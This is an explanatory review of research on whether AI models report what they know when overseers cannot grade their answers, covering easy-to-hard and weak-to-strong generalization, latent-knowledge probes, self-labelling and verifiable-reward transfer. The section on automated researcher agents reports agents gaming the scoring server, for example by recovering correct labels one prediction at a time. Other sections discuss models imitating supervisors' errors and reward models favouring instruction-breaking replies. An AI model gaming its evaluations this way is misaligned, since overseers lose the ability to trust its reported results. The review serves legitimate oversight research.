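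Fine-tuning helped most on bins close in difficulty to the training bin and helped less as the gap grew. In some cases, accuracy fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half. On ARC, fine-tuning made almost no difference on any bin. On GSM8K, the benefits carried over moderately well for Qwen models but hardly at all for Llama models.

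Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at the easy questions. Kordi and colleagues conclude that a good score on very hard problems doesn't guarantee a good score on easy ones.

### Why the results differ

Kordi and colleagues suggest that human measures of difficulty made the earlier results look better than they were. If a question's school grade is only weakly related to how hard it is for a model, then third-grade and eighth-grade questions are similar mixtures of easy and hard questions for that model. Training on either set would help about equally, so the SGR would be close to 100% even without any transfer from easy questions to hard ones.

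This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Hase and colleagues also ranked questions by how poorly smaller models predicted the answers and still found high SGRs. However, their measure used only four models, while Kordi and colleagues used thousands.

The studies also report different quantities. The SGR is a ratio of two gains, while Kordi and colleagues report a single gain. Suppose a model gets 70.0% of hard questions right without training, 70.8% after easy training and 71.0% after hard training. The SGR is 80%, the same as in the earlier example where easy training added eight points. The gain from easy training is only 0.8 points, which looks like almost no transfer.

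The model a study starts from also affects its results. Hase and colleagues got their main results from a base model, which has had no fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its arithmetic accuracy rose from about 5% to 56% with eight examples, so it had a lot of ability for the examples to draw out. Kordi and colleagues started from models already trained to follow instructions. A few more examples can't help such models as much, and poorly done fine-tuning can harm them more.

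Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning itself made the models less accurate. When Kordi and colleagues first trained models on MATH's own answers and solutions, every model got significantly worse at MATH, so they replaced the solutions with correct ones written by models. A drop in score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect side effects of the training as well as the gap in difficulty.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) also suggests that the training method matters. The researchers trained Qwen models on 802 simpler tasks, such as planning problems with few steps, and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method raised accuracy on the complex tasks except plain fine-tuning on example solutions, the method Kordi and colleagues used. Reinforcement learning worked best. Accuracy still fell as the tasks became more complex, so even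 with these more optimistic results, an overseer can't assume that a score on simple tasks will hold on complex ones. A change of format can matter more than a change in difficulty, since transfer was close to zero, or even negative, when the training and test tasks expressed the same procedures in different forms.

Finally, the studies differ in the size of the gap between training and test difficulty. Hase and colleagues usually compared two or three levels, while Kordi and colleagues could train on the easiest tenth of a set and test on the hardest tenth. But ten bins don't always cover a wider range than two or three levels. The MATH problems in Kordi and colleagues' study all came from level 5, so the ten bins divide a single level of the scale that Sun and colleagues used.

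The two sides disagree less about the direction of the effect. Hase and colleagues saw the SGR fall from 74% to 57% when they moved from eighth-grade to third-grade examples, and Kordi and colleagues saw benefits shrink as the gap in difficulty grew. Neither result gives a rule for how fast accuracy falls once questions are too hard for anyone to grade.

### Hard for people and hard for models

An overseer will usually judge difficulty by her own experience. Kordi and colleagues tested how well human measures of difficulty match the difficulty of questions for models, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Most of the correlations were below 0.3. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K. Neither measure was reliable across datasets. The number of steps had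 a correlation of −0.08 in MATH, and questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models in MMLU-Pro.

Their examples include a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest bin, and two models with over 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A postgraduate question about a technique for depositing thin films was in the easiest bin, and both models got it right.

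Hase and colleagues found that accuracy falls as school grade rises. This is compatible with these weak correlations, because average accuracy can fall with grade even when grade only weakly predicts whether the model gets a given question right. Suppose a test has equal numbers of third-grade and eighth-grade questions, and a model gets 90% of the third-grade ones and 84% of the eighth-grade ones right. The correlation between a question's grade and whether the model gets it wrong is then only about 0.09.

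In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions that were easier for people were generally easier for models too. But making models larger and training them to follow instructions had not produced a range of easy questions on which either the models made no mistakes or people reliably caught them. The researchers later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in then-new models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They described these examples as anecdotal, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested.

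The newer study supports the same warning with far more data, but its models were also small by the standards of 2026. A current model might never miss the question about the ball, but the study gives less reason to think the model's remaining mistakes would be on the questions people find hardest.

Some of the 200 questions the overseer can't grade may still be easy for the model, but she also can't assume that the model gets the simple-looking ones right. The earlier calculation, which divided her questions into easy and hard, depends on the accuracy of her labels. If she labels questions by what she finds difficult, she may miss the features that cause the model's errors.

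Item response theory can't solve this for her, because it calculates a question's difficulty from graded answers and she has no grades for these 200. She could look for features, such as the number of steps in a solution, that predict difficulty on the questions she can grade. But Kordi and colleagues found that the number of steps predicted difficulty moderately well in one set of mathematics problems and not at all in another.

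### Errors in answer keys

When a large model misses a third-grade question, the answer key may be wrong. Kordi and colleagues checked for this by reviewing samples from the hardest bins and found no systematic mislabelling. In GSM8K, for example, the answer key was wrong for five questions, less than 4% of the hardest bin.

Harder questions can have much less accurate answer keys, because the people who write and check the answers find the questions hard too. Hase and colleagues cite estimates that experts get about 90% of MMLU questions right and at most 72% of a set of difficult graduate-level science questions.

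Such errors can make a model seem less accurate on harder questions when it isn't. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on both easy and hard questions, but the answer key is wrong for 1% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. If a wrong key always marks a right answer as wrong and never matches one of the model's mistakes, the measured scores will be 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89%, on the easy questions and 0.90 × 0.80, or 72%, on the hard ones. The measured score drops by about 17 points even though the model is equally accurate on both sets.

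The opposite can also happen. A model that shares the key's mistakes gets credit for them, so the measured decline will be too small.

The SGR is less sensitive to errors in the test's answer key. If these errors cause 20% of right answers to be marked wrong, the scores of 50%, 58% and 60% in the earlier example fall to 40%, 46.4% and 48%. The SGR is still 80%, because both gains shrink by the same proportion. But errors in the hard training answers can raise the SGR by making training on hard questions less useful. In an experiment on the MMLU questions, Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions was the better choice once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

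FrontierMath shows that an answer key can contain many errors when the problems are close to the limit of what people can check. The benchmark consists of original problems by expert mathematicians, and a typical one takes a researcher several hours. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, originally had mathematicians review every problem and then re-reviewed a random sample. The second reviews found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

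The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on June 12, 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems and removed 5. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of the original 50 and removed 7.

If all of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58% on the original version. The true maximum was probably higher, since a problem can contain an error and still have the right official answer. Even so, comparing the original FrontierMath scores with scores on an easier benchmark with fewer wrong official answers would have exaggerated how much accuracy falls with difficulty.

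The errors were about as common in Tiers 1 to 3 (43%) as in Tier 4 (38%), so they may have distorted comparisons between the tiers less. On the corrected problems, one leading model did no worse on Tier 4 (88%) than on Tiers 1 to 3 (87%), according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

The second reviews, a kind of check that an overseer would normally trust, had put the error rate at about 5%. Only an AI-assisted review revealed how many errors the mathematicians had missed. Epoch AI planned a thorough human review of the flagged problems before releasing corrected scores. But that review would cover only flagged problems, and a model that makes the same mistake as the answer key won't flag it.

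## Experiments on whether a model reports what it knows

To test whether a model reports what it knows, researchers choose questions it can answer and give it poor supervision on them, or none. Then they grade its answers to see how much of its knowledge it reports.

### Honest answers about French

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report about the diamond in the vault, proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text. The overseers speak only English. They can check the model's answers about the meaning of French words with a dictionary and its answers about grammar with a textbook, but they can't check its answers about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad.

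The overseers train the model to answer questions about meaning and grammar, then ask it about tone, and bilingual people grade the answers. The model must know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. If it does badly, it probably hasn't learned to report what it knows.

Christiano guessed that training on questions about meaning and grammar wouldn't be enough to get honest answers about tone. He thought the experiment more likely to work if the overseers also penalised implausible answers about tone. Even overseers who don't know French can see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer the question of how the author feels. With enough checks like this, a model could pass only by answering truthfully or by giving very convincing false answers. Truthfulness might be easier to learn, since the model already has to be truthful about meaning and grammar.

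A reader of the proposal pointed out that the results could be hard to interpret. Suppose a model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model trained only to be coherent does so 17% of the time. The second model may be bluffing more, or it may have had less chance to learn what people mean by "tone".

Christiano's own main worry was that honest answers about French are close to text the model has already seen. He suggested that a game such as StarCraft would be a better test, if a model could learn to play without reading anything about it and then explain what was going on.

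### A weak model as the overseer

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human overseer with a small AI model. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it often got wrong. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on these labels. They also fine-tuned a fresh copy of the larger model on correct answers. They used this copy's accuracy as a ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model could do if it used everything it knew.

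They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%.

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

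| Task | PGR after plain fine-tuning | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when the supervisor is close to the student in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Little or no improvement |

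The weakest result came on the reward modelling task, in which the student had to predict which of several chatbot responses people preferred. This task was the most like the overseer's problem, because developers train reward models for questions that have no answer key. Burns and colleagues didn't know why the result was so much worse than the one for language questions.

They improved some of these figures. On the language questions, they added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, training a chain of models, each somewhat larger than its supervisor, helped. Neither method worked on all three tasks.

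### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

An overseer in the weak model's position couldn't calculate the PGR, because she would have only her own labels to grade against. Grading against them could mislead her. Suppose she labels 600 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and 400 wrongly.

| | Right where she is right | Right where she is wrong | True accuracy | Agreement with her labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
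| Student trained on her labels | 540 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 70% | 78% |
| Model trained on correct answers | 560 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 80% | 72% |

The student agrees with her on 780 questions, 540 that she labelled correctly and 240 that she labelled wrongly. The other model is more accurate, but she gives it a lower mark because it repeats fewer of her mistakes.

Real student models copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that after plain fine-tuning, students in many cases agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to imitate the errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 points over the end of training,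 but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Using the weak labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR about 10 points lower.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mathematical analysis, also warns against training too long on weak labels. It proves that, for some tasks and under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. An overseer can measure disagreement without an answer key, but she still needs a reason to believe the assumptions hold.

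More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues caution that this may not hold for human supervisors. Training gives a large model little reason to learn how a small model goes wrong, but the large model was trained on a vast amount of human writing and can predict what people will think and say. Human mistakes may therefore be much easier for it to copy, and it may become the human simulator in the vault example.

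They also warn that, as with sandwiching, the student had probably learned from human answers to similar questions. As a first check, they used an older image classifier to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. This student still did much better than its supervisor, so weak supervision can sometimes draw out abilities that a model didn't learn from people's answers.

### Reward models on unfamiliar questions

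Christiano's French experiment held back a single kind of question. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested 69 distribution shifts, which are differences between a model's training questions and its test questions. They trained reward models to pick the better of two responses to an instruction, so guessing would be right half the time.

Many of the results looked good. A 30-billion-parameter model trained only on Python programming picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time. A model trained on easy Raven matrices, puzzles where the solver finds the missing pattern in a grid, scored 75% on much harder ones. Clymer and colleagues describe the 75% as accuracy in one place and as "elicitation" in another. Elicitation is accuracy divided by the accuracy the model reaches when trained on the harder puzzles, so the actual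 accuracy may be a little lower.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote questions to find out what the reward models had learned to favour. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, and it includes a remark that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often preferred the reply that broke the instruction. They also favoured common human misconceptions over true answers. The researchers concluded that the models favoured responses that resembled internet text and hadn't learned to judge whether a response followed the instruction.

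The 30-billion-parameter reward model chose the better response in 66% of the test cases. More often, in 70% of cases, its choice matched a much cruder rule, which was to pick whichever response is more predictable to a language model. The reward model may not have been using predictability itself, since a direct test of that gave only weak support. But in ordinary training examples, the true response, the helpful response and the predictable response are usually the same one, so high accuracy on those examples doesn't show which feature the model uses.

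Clymer and colleagues also compared seven ways of training or prompting the models on 15 of the most difficult shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 94% accuracy when the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. A method that reads the model's internal state gave 86% on such questions but did better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar ones. An overseer who chose between the two by their scores on familiar questions would have picked fine-tuning, the worse method for unfamiliar ones. Even the internal-state method was close to guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts.

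These models are old and small by current standards. Within the range tested, 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger models did better on shifts that were merely large, such as from programming to history, but on average they did no better on the questions designed to expose what they had learned.

### Reading answers inside the model

A model's internal calculations might reflect what it knows even when its answers don't. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this with models they had trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular error when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given the name "Bob" accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models from 8 base models and 12 sets of questions.

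They then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Probes are simple classifiers that take in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and score whether a statement is true. On Alice's questions, the truth and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ on Bob's questions, where the model knows the right answer but gives a different one.

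The probes mostly followed the truth, especially those using the network's middle layers. Mallen and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. On the hard questions, probes that followed Bob's answers averaged 0.53, close to guessing, and probes trained on Alice's correct answers averaged 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the probes didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions.

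The best method overall recovered 88% of the gap on multiplication, 49% on subtraction and 40% on a set of science questions. Methods designed to find the truth without labelled examples did much worse when Mallen and colleagues used them as intended, on all the questions at once. One recovered 15% and another 36%, even though the researchers used correct answers to determine which end of the scale meant "true".

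The experimenters could also get a warning without getting the answer. They recorded the probes' normal scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged cases with unusual scores. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. An overseer could use such warnings to decide which answers to check again, though she would have to choose how unusual a score must be to trigger one.

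This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the vault example, because a probe trained on cases where the truth and the model's output agree could still find the truth in cases where they differ. But the experimenters had given each model this knowledge by training it on correct answers to the same kind of question. A model that goes wrong on its own may not represent the right answer as clearly.

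### Labels from the model itself

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, researchers dispensed with the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of questions so that the labels fitted together as well as possible, then trained the model on those labels. They scored each set of labels as follows:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

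Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently infer each label from all the others. Labelling every statement "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score includes a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number α sets the balance between predictability and this penalty.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a question, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck early on.

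This method worked as well as training on correct labels, both for judging arithmetic solutions and for telling truths from common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the work with a file that contained no labels. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and another model.

They also chose a task that people do badly, so people's labels would have been a poor guide. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one by the man. People were right about 60% of the time. After training on its own labels, the model was right 80% of the time, as often as after training on correct labels.

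The method failed when the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model did no better than guessing, because nothing in its training connected good poetry with the sun. So the method can only recover a distinction that the model already makes. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues from theory that the method can work because the original model is the best available starting guess about what the data look like, and coherent labels stay close to that guess.

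Coherent labels can still be false. Nineteenth-century textbooks largely agreed about the aether, so a model trained only on them could give coherent labels to statements about it and get many of them wrong.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. Another reward model assigned these scores, so they don't measure how often each assistant was right.

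### Agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, look for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model with labels from a much smaller one. The agents could submit predictions to a server that held the correct answers and sent back the PGR.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a task of choosing between chat responses. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. A PGR of 0.97 means the student did almost as well as it would have if trained on correct labels, not that it was right 97% of the time.

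In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers then tested the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline on coding. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

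Some agents raised the PGR without drawing out any of the student's knowledge. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries but had not predicted the tricks. Some shortcuts also passed the tests on different data because the same pattern held there.

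An overseer can't calculate the PGR on uncheckable questions, so she has to choose a training method that worked on checkable ones and hope it carries over. The drop from 0.94 to 0.47 between two checkable subjects is a reason to doubt that it will.

### Honest answers and right answers

In other experiments, researchers train models to be honest in general. Wang and colleagues compared techniques on a collection of models that stated things they believed to be false. The most effective techniques were fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompting the models to be honest.

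Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested more directly whether such training carries over. Their agents developed training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including stating known falsehoods under pressure and hiding uncertainty. For each behaviour, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another hidden. In all ten cases, the leading method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing also helped on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original.

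Training against a single benchmark did not carry over in this way. That fits GENIES, where a model could learn too many different lessons from a narrow set of examples, and it suggests that an overseer should ask how varied the honesty training was before relying on it. But the behaviour could be scored on all of these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues contrast their work with problems such as drawing out a model's hidden knowledge, where people may be unable to supervise the result.

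Even if the model answered honestly, some of its answers would be wrong. Suppose it could get at most 80% of the overseer's 200 ungraded questions right after training on correct answers. A method with a PGR of 100% would then still leave about 40 wrong answers. The answers would reflect what the model had learned, including its mistakes, and the overseer would have no way to measure the 80% accuracy.

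Lie detection also misses sincere mistakes. Anthropic researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, including cases where a model contradicts its own stated belief. To find these cases, they asked the model a question neutrally, then asked again under pressure to answer differently, and counted a contradiction as a lie. An overseer could use this comparison even on a question she can't answer, because it needs only the model's two replies. But a model that is sincerely mistaken will give the same wrong answer both times.

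## Experiments on training with automatic checks and testing without them

Developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can grade the answers. Many of the questions people ask models have no answer key, and a computer can't grade them. Several research groups have tested whether this training also improves a model's answers to those questions.

### Answer keys and reward models

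A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, the rule can be as simple as this:

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise

In one training problem, the model must find the probability that a random arrangement of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 is an odd number. Any solution that ends in 3/4 gets a score of 1. For programming problems, the check runs the code against tests.

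A request to recommend affordable places to stay in Hong Kong has no answer key. Developers can instead use a reward model, which scores the whole response.

Verifiable rewards are usually less noisy than a reward model's scores, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review. But models may rarely receive these rewards on hard problems, and the rewards tend to capture "only a narrow notion of quality". For example, a check of the final answer can miss mistakes in the working. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), about 34% of 46,836 solutions to arithmetic word problems failed further automatic checks even though they all reached the right answer. Most failed because of arithmetic errors or inconsistent intermediate values, although some of these rejections were mistaken.

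Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that mathematics has become a popular stand-in for general reasoning. The hope is that a model that learns to plan, try alternatives and check its work on mathematics problems will do the same when it drafts a legal memo. An overseer could then take a rising mathematics score as a sign that the memos were improving too.

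### Equal at mathematics, unequal in conversation

Most comparisons between the two training methods change the prompts and the reward together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. Each main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and used 5,000 prompts and the same optimiser. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web with reference answers (mostly in science and engineering), chat requests, or a mixture. The reward came from a verifier, which checks answers against a key, or from a reward model.

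They then tested the models on questions with and without answer keys. MATH500 has 500 competition problems with known answers. AlpacaEval has 805 open-ended requests, and an AI judge compares each response with one from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for the length of its responses.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval win rate |
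|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the win rate by more than 25 points, which is some evidence that training on checkable questions also helps on uncheckable ones. But training on chat with a reward model raised it by 57 points, even though the two models were almost equally good at mathematics. One solved 399 of the 500 problems and the other 396.

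An overseer who could grade only the mathematics would have had no good reason to prefer either model. Across the eight reinforcement learning runs from this base model, MATH500 scores ranged from 77.6% to 81.0%, while win rates ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%. When Yin and colleagues repeated one run with a different random seed, its MATH500 score changed by 2 points and its win rate by 1.5. Chance could therefore explain much of the range in MATH500 scores, but not the range in win rates.

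The win rate depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with a reward model added only 4.4 points when the model trained on mathematics prompts, where responses differ little except in the answer, but 12.7 points when it trained on web questions. Training with a verifier on more questions didn't make up the difference. A model that other researchers had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web prompts had a win rate of 30.3%.

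The chat-trained model also got better at mathematics without an answer key, though only 4.4% of its training prompts were about mathematics or statistics. This fits Hase and colleagues' idea that a little training brings out abilities a base model already has. The untrained model solved about 33% of 90 harder competition problems at least once in 32 attempts, while the model trained on mathematics with a verifier averaged 14% on a single attempt.

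### Starting from a model that already follows instructions

Some of the rise from 4.3% to 29.9% may come simply from the model learning to answer like an assistant. On Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended requests, 26% of the base model's responses ran to the length limit. After training on mathematics with a verifier, 3% did.

Yin and colleagues also trained a Llama model that could already follow instructions. Training it on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval win rate only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training it on chat with a reward model raised the rate to 35.1%.

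In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a larger Llama model that also already followed instructions. They trained it on mathematics with a verifier, on chat with a reward model, or on both.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 36.2% |
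| Chat only | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Both together | 57.3% | 65.6% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3% | 78.8% |

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 11 points and the win rate by 4 points. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this result as no transfer. The model with the highest win rate had the lowest mathematics score.

Chat training had opposite effects on mathematics in the two studies. It raised the MATH500 score by almost 8 points in Yin and colleagues' main experiment and lowered it by 12 points in Lanchantin and colleagues' study. The starting model can't fully explain the difference, because chat training also slightly improved mathematics in the smaller Llama model, from 43.6% to 47.2%. The studies also used different reward models, chat prompts and training algorithms, any of which could have caused the difference. Lanchantin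 and colleagues noticed that responses grew longer during chat training because their reward model gave longer responses higher scores.

Training on both together kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and slightly increased the gain in chat. Yin and colleagues also got good results from mixtures, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a widely capable open model trained with verifiable rewards for some tasks and a reward model for others. Mixing is therefore a sensible choice for a developer. But good chat scores after mixed training are not evidence that skill at mathematics carries over, because the model was also trained on chat. To test whether it does, an overseer would need a kind of question that was missing from both parts of the training.

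### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model only on mathematics, then tested it on other subjects that have answer keys. They trained one version by reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward and another by fine-tuning on correct solutions from a larger model.

| Test | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
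| MATH500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

The two versions differed by less than 3 points on MATH500 but by almost 28 on following instructions. Huan and colleagues also found that, among more than 20 existing models, those trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other tasks more consistently. They found that fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour far more than reinforcement learning did, even on unrelated tasks. When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned version filled its reasoning with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", as if it were working through a difficult problem.

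They summarised transfer with an index, which is a model's average relative gain on other tasks divided by its average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. The version trained by reinforcement learning had an index of 29 across four tests that need little reasoning. Most of that comes from CoQA, where the base model's score was so low that an 18-point rise nearly tripled it. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5.

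Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic about reinforcement learning. *Breaking Barriers* compared 18 existing models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects the training had covered and fell by 3.2 points in others. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects.

These models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems. Gains carried over between mathematics and programming, but not from either to questions about law, finance and medicine. Training on less structured subjects did help with mathematics and programming, much as chat training had helped with mathematics in Yin and colleagues' experiment.

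Hu and colleagues may disagree with Huan and colleagues partly because the two groups started with different models. Huan and colleagues used a base model with a lot of untapped ability. Hu and colleagues mostly used models that their developers had already fine-tuned, and the Llama results suggest that verifiable rewards improve such models less.

Both groups graded answers against a key, so they measured transfer from some checkable questions to others. If gains in mathematics don't carry over to legal questions with an answer key, an overseer has little reason to expect them to carry over to legal questions without one. If the gains do carry over, that is weaker evidence about the questions without a key, because questions with keys may leave out what matters most in legal work.

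Developers often train medical models on closed-ended questions and use another AI model as the judge when answers are hard to verify, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026). But *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) notes that the right prescription may depend on whether someone first checked the patient's kidney function and allergies. A model could earn full marks for naming the right drug in an exam question that supplies this information, but fail to ask for it in a clinic.

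### What the judges measure

The win rates on open-ended requests depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues switched the judge to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the win rate fell from 29.9% to 8.9% for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier, and from 61.2% to 21.9% for the chat-trained model. The chat-trained model still led, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. It also wrote longer responses, though it kept a clear lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

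These checks make it more likely that judges really prefer the chat-trained model's responses, but they don't show that the responses are more often true. A judge could still prefer a friendly, well-organised response that recommends a Hong Kong hotel that closed years ago.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, give an example of approval rising while accuracy on one test fell. When they trained a model with a newer reward model, its average chat score rose from 35.4 to 39.0, but its score on a corrected version of MMLU fell from 61.7% to 47.7%. Its score on another test of factual knowledge rose by about 3 points, so its accuracy didn't fall on every test. Human evaluators agreed with the AI judge that their model beat two others on chat requests, but human preference also measures approval.

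A reward that developers call verifiable may still measure approval. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted a better reward for creative writing because models trained with ordinary reward models often added long explanations of how well they had met a request, even when they hadn't. They trained a judge using people's recorded preferences between pairs of texts as the answer key. They then rewarded the writing model whenever the judge preferred its text to another of the model's attempts, with no answer key for the stories themselves.

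The gap in win rates may therefore exaggerate how much Yin and colleagues' two models differed in accuracy. On GPQA, the chat-trained model got 97 of 198 graduate-level science questions right and the model trained on mathematics with a verifier got 86. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, but two runs with identical settings differed by 4 points on the same test. The models' similar mathematics scores could reflect similar accuracy in other subjects, with the models differing mostly in how well they presented their answers.

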